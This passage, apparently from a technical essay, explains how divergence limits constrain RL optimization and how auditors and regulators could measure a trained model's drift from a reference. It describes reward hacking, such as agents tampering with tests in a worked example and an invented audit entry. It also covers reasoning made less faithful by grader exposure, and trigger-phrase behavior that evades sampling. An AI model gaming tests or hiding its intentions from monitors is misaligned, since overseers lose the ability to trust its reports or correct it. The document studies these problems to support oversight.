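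Even when the harm comes from single actions, small risks add up. If each action has the full 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ chance of disaster that a cap of 10 nats allows, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in 100,000 actions is 89%.

Carey (2019) identified another condition in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, which splits true performance into the proxy reward the designer wrote down and a hidden reward the designer left out. The quantilizer's guarantee holds if the hidden reward has an upper limit, as when the designer forgot only to penalize some bad actions. Without an upper limit, the guarantee can fail completely. As an invented example, suppose half of the human's actions have a hidden reward of +1,000 and half −1,000. The human averages zero, but if the proxy ranks all the bad actions higher, a 0.5-quantilizer averages −1,000. When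 hidden rewards can be arbitrarily good or bad, only copying the human gives any guarantee.

In his experiments with three simple games, RL agents trained on the proxy got high proxy rewards but low true ones, and the quantilizers outperformed them in all three. Compared with plain imitation of human players, though, quantilizing clearly helped in only one game and did slightly worse in the other two. Those two included the only game where the guarantee applied in theory, a pinball simulator with a penalty for trapping the ball. One likely reason is that his quantilizers were neural networks that only approximated the best human games, so the exact cap no longer applied.

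### When the reference is unsafe

All these guarantees limit risk only to a multiple of the reference's risk. If the trusted model does something harmful once in 10,000 answers, best-of-1,000 can raise that to as much as one in ten. So the reference has to be very safe for the guarantee to be useful, and a language model that imitates safe people may not be safe enough.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that a small KL divergence from an imitator doesn't imply a small divergence from the people it imitates. Suppose the people never take a certain action, while both the imitator and the RL policy take it 1% of the time. The RL policy's divergence from the imitator is zero, and KL(people‖imitator) is only 0.014 bits, but KL(RL policy‖people) is infinite. Imitation training reduces KL(people‖imitator), which hardly penalizes the imitator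 for occasionally doing things people never do.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates and favors simple ones. One hypothesis is that they will go on behaving as they always have. Another is that they will do so until some new event happens, and then do whatever gets the most reward. If the second takes Δ more bits to write as a program, it starts with 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. Both predict the same behavior before the event, so data from that period can't change this ratio. When the event happens, an RL policy can switch to seeking reward while diverging from the imitator by about Δ bits or less.

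More training data barely helps, because it only rules out events that have already happened, and something simple and new can always happen later. Limiting max-divergence doesn't help either, because the imitator gives the reward-seeking behavior a probability of at least about 2^−Δ, so the largest log-ratio is at most about Δ bits.

A real language model is not an ideal imitator, so the theorem applies only loosely. To test its relevance, Cohen and colleagues ran RL on Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, with a KL penalty toward the original. The base model rarely gave simple behaviors a very low probability, and the RL policy exploited this. They considered the results bad but not catastrophic. They suggest using an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. In theory this avoids the problem, but the ideal version takes too much computation to run, so they couldn't test it.

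A limit on total variation distance is worse than a limit on KL divergence, because a policy within a distance of 0.01 of the reference can give any action a probability of 1%, even one that a perfectly trustworthy reference would never take.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

A limit on KL divergence doesn't always ensure that optimizing an imperfect reward does any good. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this depends on how common extreme errors in the reward are. The paper writes the proxy reward as the true value V plus an error X.

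A KL limit doesn't cap the average proxy reward if that reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model. A policy that raises the probability of scoring above a very high threshold t to c/t, for a constant c, adds at least about c to the average. Its divergence from the reference model is roughly c/t times the log of the factor by which such scores have become more likely. For a heavy-tailed reward, that log grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t rises. With an exponential tail, the log grows in proportion to t, so the divergence doesn't vanish.

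The table gives an example in which a score above t has probability 1/t³ under the reference.

| Threshold t (illustration) | New chance of a score above t | Gain in average reward | KL | Order-2 Rényi divergence | Max-divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.22 bits | 16.6 bits | 23.3 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0004 bits | 26.6 bits | 43.2 bits |

Both policies gain the same amount of proxy reward. The second has almost no KL divergence because it relies on even rarer and more extreme answers, but its other two divergences are larger.

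If the extreme scores come from the error and the true value is light-tailed, such a policy is hardly better than the reference. By the same reasoning as for the square-root limit on reward, a KL divergence near zero allows almost no gain in a light-tailed quantity. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". The name is a little misleading, because the policy need not be worse than the original model.

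The problem extends beyond KL. Kwa and colleagues also studied a quantilizer that keeps only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the proxy's errors are independent of the true value and their tail is heavy enough compared with the true value's, the average true value falls back to the reference's as the threshold rises. The quantilizer's cap on harm still holds, but a very selective quantilizer gives no benefit over the reference.

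Light-tailed errors do much less damage if they are independent of the true value. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(β(V + X)), which is e^(βV) times e^(βX), where V is the true value and X is the error. If the two are independent, the distribution of true value shifts exactly as it would under a perfect reward. The error only adds to the divergence, which uses up bits without raising the true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

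The result depends heavily on the independence assumption, which the paper acknowledges probably fails in practice. It gives an example in which V is normally distributed and the error averages zero for every value of V, but only mediocre answers, with V between −1 and 1, have any error. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers. The paper gives the limiting true value as 0, but it is 1, because mediocre answers with higher V need a smaller error to reach the same high score. Either way, true value stops improving, even though the error is light-tailed and unbiased.

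They also favor dependence as the explanation for the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured. Light-tailed, independent errors wouldn't cause the fall, but if errors depend on the quality of the answer, a policy that seeks out high errors may find answers that are also bad. Another explanation they mention is that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and later open models did not.

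### Are real rewards heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from the chatbot Llama 2. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. A light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error, but doesn't prove it.

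Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. Even the best one was useless for the attack. Llama 2 was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1% of the time would take a divergence of 13.35 nats (19.3 bits), and doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Keeping the best of about 1.7 million ordinary answers has the same divergence and would raise the average reward far more.

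These tests are old and covered only two models, and the search could examine only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. Zhang and colleagues later made rewards heavy-tailed artificially and, in a separate experiment, attacked a reward model by searching for high-scoring tokens. They report heavier tails under attack. The scores under attack seem more relevant than those of ordinary answers, because training also searches for high scores. In both experiments, penalizing a higher-order Rényi divergence reduced the extreme scores and kept proxy and gold reward in closer agreement than a KL penalty did.

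For any reward with a finite standard deviation σ under the reference, the average gain is at most σ·√χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the reference. This holds however heavy the reward's tail is, so a limit on chi-squared divergence limits the gain in proxy reward where a limit on KL divergence may not.

Kwa and colleagues don't claim that real training will end in catastrophic Goodhart. The bad policies are only one of many families that earn high rewards, and the details of training determine which one RL finds. Bounded rewards, such as the pass-or-fail verifiers and weighted rubrics in much current RL, also rule out the extreme case. But Kwa and colleagues warn against simply capping rewards when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. A stock-trading agent with a capped reward, for example, would have no reason to avoid enormous losses.

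### Chi-squared divergence over states

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use chi-squared divergence to guarantee a minimum gain in *true* reward. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r under the base policy. With both gains in standard deviations under that policy, their theorem is

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

This holds because the proxy equals r times the true reward plus a remainder whose variance under the base policy is 1 − r². By the earlier limit of σ·√χ², a policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²)·χ²). Any further proxy gain must come from the true reward.

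The guarantee weakens quickly as n grows. The chi-squared divergence of best-of-n is at most n²/(2n − 1) − 1. With an invented correlation of 0.8 between the proxy and true rewards, and normally distributed proxy scores, the theorem guarantees a true gain of 0.44 standard deviations for best-of-4 and 0.19 for best-of-16. It guarantees no gain once n reaches 22, where the KL divergence is only about 3 bits. These are worst-case figures. If the two rewards were jointly normal, best-of-16 would gain 1.41 standard deviations.

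Laidlaw and colleagues also change what the divergence compares. The usual penalty compares the two policies' probabilities for the next action in each situation. Theirs compares the policies' "occupancy measures", which describe how often a policy gets into each situation and takes each action there. A policy that controls insulin for a diabetic patient could give slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step and look almost identical by the usual penalty, while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A simulated episode in this environment has 5,760 steps, so an average of 0.01 bits per action adds up to 57.6 bits.

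The two comparisons are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer, because no later situation follows from that answer. They can differ for agents that act over many turns.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments where optimizing the proxy alone gave a lower true reward than the base policy. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

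| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL over actions | Chi-squared over states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

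Comparing states made a large difference in glucose control and the gridworld. The case for chi-squared over KL is weaker, because KL over states did best in the pandemic simulator, at −10.24, and the chatbot's two scores differ by less than the spread between runs. The figures also use whichever penalty strength gave each method the best true reward, and a developer wouldn't have the true reward in practice. To apply the penalty, the researchers also had to train another network to estimate how the two policies' states differed.

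Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in some environments the gain the theorem guarantees over the base policy is never positive, even though a better policy exists. If the only improvements lie in situations that the base policy never reaches, any better policy has infinite chi-squared divergence from the base policy, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) criticizes divergence limits mainly for this dependence on the base policy. If the base policy is poor, a strict limit keeps the new policy poor, and a loose one lets it exploit the proxy reward. The paper proposes correcting the proxy reward instead, by comparing the new policy's behavior with the base policy's and learning which actions the proxy overrates.

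In four of the same environments, with a harder version of the gridworld, their method outperformed training with the best divergence penalty they found, which was KL over states or over states and actions, not chi-squared. Their method needs a lot of feedback, from 361 to 6,241 comparisons per round depending on the environment, and they generated the comparisons from the true reward instead of asking people. Still, the criticism is right that a limit on divergence can keep a new policy close to a good one but can't produce the good policy.

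## Using the measure in an audit

A limit on divergence is of little use unless someone outside the training team can check it. An auditor who receives a model and is asked how far training pushed it can't start measuring right away, because the answer depends on the starting point, the prompts and the sampling settings. The auditor first has to turn the question into a claim that a measurement could contradict, such as "RL moved this model by at most 25 bits per answer from the checkpoint saved before RL, on the prompts our customers send."

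No sample of answers can confirm a cap on max-divergence, so the auditor would have to inspect the process that enforces it. The claim that a model is not overoptimized is about gold reward, which KL divergence doesn't measure.

The auditor must also specify whether "the model" in the claim includes its standing instructions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of the chatbot Grok on X got a version with modified standing instructions three times in 2025. Such a change can alter behavior a great deal without changing the weights. The auditor can give both models the same instructions to measure training alone, or give each model the instructions it had in service to measure what users experienced.

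### From the claim to a figure

The auditor needs the reference checkpoint and some reason to believe it is the right one, since measuring from a checkpoint partway through RL would miss the optimization done before it. The auditor can check that the file's cryptographic fingerprint matches the one the developer logged when saving it, and that the checkpoint reproduces the scores in the training log for the start of RL.

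Records for open models are often patchy. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) drew on a collection of 1,018 models but used only 66 pairs of base and fine-tuned models, citing incomplete information about base models as one constraint.

The prompts should come from at least three sources: ordinary traffic, tasks like those used in RL, and situations where a mistake would have serious consequences. The auditor should choose the prompts and set each group's weight before seeing any results.

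The auditor follows the sampling procedure described earlier, with an added control for quantization, which means storing a model's weights at lower precision. Providers often do this to save money, but it also changes the model's probabilities. Kishino and colleagues found a median divergence of 0.44 bits per byte of text between models and their 8-bit versions, compared with 0.40 between base models and their fine-tuned versions. These figures come from the half-variance approximation on fixed texts, so they don't carry over to sampled answers, but they suggest that rounding can be mistaken for training. As a control, the auditor can compare the reference with a copy of itself at the precision used in service.

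### Breaking the figure down

The overall divergence is an average over prompt types, weighted by their shares, so splitting it by type takes no new data. To split it by behavior, the auditor also samples answers from the reference and labels both sets, for example as "tampers with the tests" or "doesn't". If P(b) and Q(b) are the shares of the two models' answers with label b, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(b) · log₂ [ P(b) / Q(b) ] + Σ P(b) · KL(P within b‖Q within b).

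The first sum measures the change in how often each behavior occurs. The second measures all the remaining change, which is among answers that share a label.

As an illustration, take a set of coding tasks on which the divergence is 95 bits per answer and the share of answers that tamper with the tests has risen from 2% to 30%. The first sum is

0.3 · log₂(0.3/0.02) + 0.7 · log₂(0.7/0.98) = 1.17 − 0.34 = 0.83 bits.

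The other 94 bits come from things like wording, length and coding style. The most important change accounts for less than 1% of the total, and an auditor who reported only the total would have missed it.

The auditor records the proxy reward, the gold reward and the behavioral test results for both models alongside the divergence. If the proxy reward rises while the gold reward barely changes, that is a sign of exploitation at any divergence. The scores also help check the measured divergence. If the pass rate on some tasks rises from 41% to 68%, the divergence on those tasks must be at least 0.21 bits, by the grouping argument used for the two Qwen copies. If the measured value is clearly lower, there is an error in the measurement, perhaps in the reference or the temperature.

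Behavioral tests also have gaps. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed.

### What each level of access allows

| Access to both models | What the auditor can find |
|---|---|
| Weights | KL divergence in either direction, on any prompts, with the less noisy token-by-token estimator |
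| Probabilities for any text the auditor supplies | KL divergence from sampled answers, if the provider's figures are accurate |
| Probabilities of the few likeliest next tokens | A minimum for the divergence, and very sensitive detection of changes |
| Text only | Detection of changes, and a weaker minimum from the rates of different behaviors |

Many commercial services offer nothing beyond the third level, and most offer less. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues tested 710 working endpoints (model services that software can query) on the gateway OpenRouter, and 164 (23%) returned the probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

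An auditor can use such lists to find a minimum for the divergence. For each token in the trained model's answer, the auditor gives the reference model the answer up to that point, requests one more token, and looks up the probability of the token that actually came next. If that token isn't on the list, its probability is at most the lowest one listed. Using that lowest probability instead can only make the log-ratio too small, so the average is still a minimum for the divergence. This takes one request per token, and the service has to let users supply the start of an answer.

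Whether an auditor can get the weights depends mostly on security and trust. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that technical information improves the quality of an audit but increases the risk of leaks. They list options including tiers of access, time limits, and a "clean room" for working with sensitive material.

Outside reviewers sometimes see unpublished material and may still disagree with the developer. Anthropic shared some with METR, an independent evaluator, for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and METR judged that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion.

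Outsiders can't even collect text from a model that its developer uses only internally. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, describes one that is somewhat more capable than the company's Mythos 5.

### Detecting a change from text alone

An auditor who can see only the text that two models produce can still test whether the models are the same. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) asked each model to continue 25 snippets from Wikipedia, an average of 10 times per snippet. They then counted how often two continuations of the same snippet had the same token in the same position. If the models are identical, continuations from different models should agree as often as continuations from the same model. The test score is the agreement among the first model's continuations, plus the agreement among the second's, minus twice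 the agreement between the two models.

Repeatedly drawing both sets from the reference model showed how large a score chance alone can produce. With false alarms limited to 5%, the test's median detection rate for quantized and watermarked models was 77.4%. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were not. In the summer of 2024, the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than $1.

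Later methods are cheaper and more sensitive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send a model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. These probabilities vary between identical requests, so the test compares averages. On 290 altered copies of five open models, it had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the 2024 test. AUC is the chance that an altered copy scores higher than an unaltered one, and guessing would give 0.5. A year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 instead of $146.

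They also monitored 189 real endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two never replied and two said they couldn't share details.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that needs only the text a model returns. It searches for prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At temperature 0, tiny numerical fluctuations determine which token is returned, so repeated requests produce both. A slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens stops appearing. With five such prompts and three requests for each, the method detected changes with an AUC of 0.9, at a cost of $2.20 for a year of hourly checks. The 2024 test reached only 0.61 at the same cost. The new method detected a single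 step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87.

Over 23 days, the method found 8 lasting changes among 53 commercial endpoints. For one of these changes, Together AI's public changelog confirmed that the company had replaced a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a 14-billion-parameter one. In a broader survey, the method couldn't be set up on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning.

An audit can still miss small changes. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), none of three methods reliably detected the 8-bit versions of two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Detection also depends on the prompt. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a 4-bit version of a small Qwen model gave telltale answers to 42% of queries when the prompt allowed many different answers. With a more predictable prompt, it did so for 6%, about the same as the false-alarm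 rate. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), benchmark scores are also weak evidence, especially for quantized models.

### Why these tests give no figure in bits

The score in the 2024 test is a distance that can't be converted to bits. It equals the sum of the squared differences between the two models' token probabilities at each position. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the probability of one rises from 50% to 51%. The score is 0.0002 and the divergence is 0.0003 bits. If the probability rises from 0.001% to 1.001% instead, the score is still 0.0002, but the divergence is 0.085 bits, about 300 times as large. The score also ignores how tokens at different positions depend on each other, so it can be zero for two models that differ.

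The method based on ties is even less suited to measuring the size of a change, because it detects small changes by exaggerating them. If two tokens have probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9% and training swaps them, the divergence at temperature 1 is only about 0.00001 bits. At temperature 0, however, the first token of the output can change every time, just as it could if the whole model were replaced.

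An auditor could instead estimate the probabilities by sampling. A 500-token answer with 3 bits of improbability per token will practically never appear twice, so the auditor has to sample one token at a time. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) proposes this for services that don't return probabilities, which at the time included Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

Tokens that never appear in the sample are a problem because they get an estimated probability of zero. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026), which estimates word probabilities to test whether a text was in a model's training data, avoids this by adding a small constant to each estimate. The choice of constant can determine the divergence, as can the choice of the tiny numbers that software substitutes for zeros. Suppose the trained model produces a certain token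 half the time, the reference produces it once in a million times, and it doesn't appear in 1,000 samples from the reference. The true log-ratio is 18.9 bits, but a constant of one in 10,000 gives 12.3 bits and a constant of one in 100 million gives 25.6.

Behavior rates are more useful because they need only text and involve common events. The rise in test tampering from 2% to 30% means the divergence is at least 0.83 bits, ignoring sampling error. All of these methods also need text from the reference model. If that earlier model has gone offline before the audit, the auditor can use only the text that someone saved.

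### Readings that mislead

A low figure may only mean that the prompts didn't trigger the behavior that changed. If a model acts differently only when a request contains a certain phrase, its divergence on all other requests can be zero, and a random sample will probably not include the phrase. Sometimes there are signs of a hidden change, such as a few answers with log-ratios far above the rest, or a figure that jumps when the auditor adds prompts from the RL tasks. Without such signs, the auditor can only say which kinds of prompts the figure covers.

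As we saw with forgetting, KL(policy‖reference) also barely rises when the model stops doing something. Dropping a behavior that appeared in 0.1% of the reference's answers can add as little as 0.0014 bits. The auditor can look for dropped behavior by sampling from the reference and finding answers that the trained model would almost never write.

Harmless changes in style can raise the divergence. They usually show up as many small log-ratios spread over whole answers and all kinds of prompts, with no change in the behavioral tests. As a rough check, the auditor can instruct the reference model to write in the new style and measure again. If the divergence falls sharply, style explains much of it.

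The per-token average can miss a change of plan. An agent that decides to edit the tests instead of fixing the program can write every later sentence just as the reference model would have after the same decision. The average then looks ordinary, and the change appears only in the behavior labels or as high log-ratios at the few tokens where the agent commits to the plan. A low figure for the reasoning isn't reassuring either, because researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute found in June 2026 that a KL penalty can make a model's stated reasoning less faithful to what it does.

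The reference may be lost or already heavily optimized. UK AISI ran into the second problem with the open GPT-OSS models, which OpenAI had already post-trained before the researchers began their own post-training. A supposedly untrained checkpoint is suspect if it already writes long chains of reasoning, refuses requests in polished language or passes most of the RL tasks. In that case, the auditor should describe the result as the change since that checkpoint and, if possible, add a second figure from an older model. If no earlier model survives, the auditor cannot report a figure.

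### What developers disclose about training pressure

Auditors can use developers' records to decide where to look. Some of the most specific disclosures concern how often the reward depended on the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). If a grader sees the reasoning, training can favor reasoning that the grader scores highly, which makes the reasoning less reliable as evidence of what the model intends to do.

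Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects several of these cases. In the largest, described in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. The same error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The system card for Opus 4.6 had already disclosed a separate error, which affected less than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training. According to a news report on Webull, Anthropic later put the share for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 2.7% or more and aimed to get it below 0.1%.

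An exposure share is the fraction of episodes in which a certain pressure could have acted, while a divergence measures how far the outputs moved for any reason. Exposure in a large share of episodes may have had no effect if the grader ignored the reasoning, and exposure in a small share may have mattered.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* makes the second point about OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, where the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. OpenAI's evidence that this did little harm removed about 80% of the reviewer's added concern. But the reviewer says the public evidence doesn't rule out that the model mentioned misaligned goals in 0.1% of the affected episodes and learned to stop doing so. OpenAI keeps the scale of its RL confidential, and it may be so large that even this fraction amounts to more training than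 most experiments on the subject have used. A divergence figure wouldn't settle the matter, because losing such a rare behavior would barely change it.

The most direct comparison is with a second training run that leaves out the error. OpenAI reran GPT-5.4 Instant this way and found no effect on its measure of how well the reasoning can be monitored, but it did not rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking. An auditor with the models from both runs could measure the divergence between their reasoning. This would need a control, because two runs that differ only in random seed also diverge. Kishino and colleagues found a divergence of about 0.1 bits per byte between such runs of a small model.

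Redwood Research also suggests two checks on the records themselves. One is to read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function received. If 8% of all its inputs contain reasoning, the chance of seeing none in the sample is about 1 in 4,000, but if only 0.01% do, the chance is 99%. The other check is to change only the reasoning in some episodes and see whether the reward changes. A developer can automate this and run it on far more episodes.

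### A specimen entry

All the names and numbers in this entry are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | RL moved the assistant by at most 25 bits per answer, on average, from the checkpoint saved before RL, on ordinary customer traffic |
| Models | Release 4.2, and the SFT checkpoint from March 3. The checkpoint's fingerprint and coding score match the training log |
| Access | Both sets of weights, in a clean room, and the reward logs |
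| Prompts | 1,200 in English, 300 of each type, fixed in advance and weighted by traffic |
| Settings | Temperature 1, no token shortlist, same standing instructions, reasoning included, 4,000-token limit |
| Control | SFT checkpoint against its own 8-bit version: 0.6 bits per answer |
| KL(release‖checkpoint) | 21.7 ± 1.3 bits per answer (15.0 ± 0.9 nats) |
| By prompt type | General questions (60% of traffic): 12 ± 1.6 bits. Writing (25%): 18 ± 2.0. Coding (10%): 95 ± 6.8. Dangerous requests (5%): 9 ± 1.7 |
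| Changed behavior | On coding tasks, tampering with tests rose from 6 to 90 of 300 answers. This accounts for 0.83 of the 95 bits |
| Dropped behavior | 14 of the checkpoint's 300 coding answers warned that the code was untested. None of the release's did |
| Rewards | Tests used in training: 41% passed before RL, 68% after. Hidden tests: 39% before, 44% after |
| Training records | The reward function saw the reasoning in 3% of episodes, all of them coding tasks |
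| Not covered | Other languages, longer conversations, behavior that depends on rare phrases |
| Finding | The claim holds for this traffic. It is not evidence that the release is safe for coding, where the model now tampers with the tests in 30% of answers and most of the gain in reward does not appear on hidden tests |

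## Using the measure as a threshold in rules

An audit tests one claim about one model, but a legal threshold has to apply to every developer. The European Union's threshold is currently based on the computation used in training. A divergence threshold would instead be based on how much the model's outputs changed. It would cover some cases that a compute threshold misses, but a developer could get under it without making the model any safer.

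### What the rules count now

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* gives the text of the EU's AI Act as of July 27, 2026, after that year's amendments. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and classifies it as posing systemic risk. Its provider, the company that puts it on the market, has extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents.

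According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider whose model is above the line can argue that the model lacks such capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

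A separate test covers companies that modify someone else's model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the modifier as a provider only if the modification leads to a "significant change in the model's generality ...". The indicator of such a change is again compute, and the modification has to use more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other.

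The Commission chose a relative threshold because compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data. A modified model usually has about as many parameters as the original, so one third of the compute means roughly one third of the data. If the original model had learned from a hypothetical 15 trillion tokens, a company would become a provider only if it fine-tuned the model on about 5 trillion. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the threshold at present. Its guidelines aren't legally binding, but it bases its enforcement on them.

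The one-third test applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies a model. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, any further training by the original provider counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer can therefore train its own model with any amount of RL without the Commission treating the result as a new model.

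California's SB 53 and a New York bill, both from 2025, also focus on developers of the most advanced models. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) group both with the AI Act as examples of regulation aimed at what those companies build and release.

### What compute misses

Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI argue that such regulation works less well as more progress comes from outside the base model. They describe three sources of this progress.

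"Inference gain" comes from spending more compute when the model answers. In one example, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini after researchers had it generate many solutions and combine them repeatedly. "Systems gain" comes from additions such as tools, elaborate prompts, teams of agents, and fine-tuning for a narrow use. Google's Big Sleep, for instance, gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. "Asset gain" comes from resources that the developer never had, such as classified data. It is hard to estimate how large this gain could be, but in research from 2023, specialized data improved performance as much as 1,000 times more pretraining compute would have.

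They consider the objection that the base model still limits what these additions can achieve, and accept that many of the best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. They answer that cheap additions let many more people reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the highest level still depends on the base model. That seems right, and it is a reason to supplement compute thresholds rather than drop them.

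The EU's modification test looks weakest when applied to fine-tuning. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warns that compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as fine-tuning, distillation and small specialized models improve. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that a fine-tuned model can have different biases and risks from the original. The guidelines don't specify who must ensure that changes below the one-third threshold comply with the Act. Orrick interprets this as leaving the duty with the original provider, which may have had no part in the change.

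### The case for measuring the change itself

The Commission's test judges whether a modification changed the model significantly by how much compute the modification used. A divergence threshold would be based on the change itself. A rule with such a threshold could cover a fine-tune that costs a few hundred dollars and alters most of the model's answers, and could require a new evaluation before anyone releases the result. It could also apply to the original developer's own updates, which the one-third test doesn't cover.

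The measure would catch much less of what Goemans and colleagues describe. If the regulator compares two sets of weights on the same prompts, fine-tuning is the only one of their examples that would change the figure. Tools, extra computation at answer time and classified documents all leave the weights unchanged. Comparing whole systems would cover more, but the probability of a system's final answer, like that of a reasoning model's, is usually impossible to calculate.

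Neither Article 51 nor the Commission's test for modified models uses KL divergence, and no EU technical standard does either. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any harmonized standards for general-purpose models.

*Clause AI-6*, a specification that one person published online, would require the KL divergence between a deployed model's output and a cryptographically sealed baseline to stay below a certified limit at every measurement.

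The closest proposal linked to EU institutions uses other measures. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) suggests two ways to measure how much a modification changed a model's behavior. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study, but outside experts wrote it and it does not represent the Commission's position.

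Their preferred method scores both models in four cognitive domains and adds up the absolute differences. Unlike KL divergence, these distances add correctly over successive modifications, as long as no later change reverses an earlier one. But the method can miss a model that gained one narrow, dangerous skill, because it measures broad changes.

The alternative compares the models' answers to multiple-choice questions with a score called CAPA:

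CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each samples from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest treating a modified model as new if its CAPA score with the original falls below a fixed threshold. They warn that the score depends strongly on which questions the tester uses.

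Another problem with a fixed threshold is that a model can score 0 against an exact copy of itself, the same as two unrelated models would. Suppose a model gives 70% to the right option and 10% to each of three wrong ones on every question. Its observed agreement with an exact copy is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1², or 0.52. Its expected agreement is 0.7² + 0.3²/3, which is also 0.52, so the score is 0. A regulator could fix this by comparing the score with the one the original model gets against itself. KL divergence doesn't need this correction, because it is zero for identical models.

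Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for either measure. They consider where to set one a question of policy and law, which more data on real modifications could inform.

### Reference, repeatability and harm

A workable threshold needs a fixed reference, a measurement that other people can repeat, a known link to harm, and some resistance to gaming.

The reference model is easy to establish when a company fine-tunes an open model, because anyone can download the original. It is harder when a company fine-tunes through a provider's online service, because the provider may be the only one with both sets of weights. A model trained from scratch on a stronger model's answers has no earlier version to use as the reference. For a developer's own updates, the rule would have to name one checkpoint, and the best choice is probably the last one that went through a full evaluation. Someone outside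 the company should keep a copy of that checkpoint.

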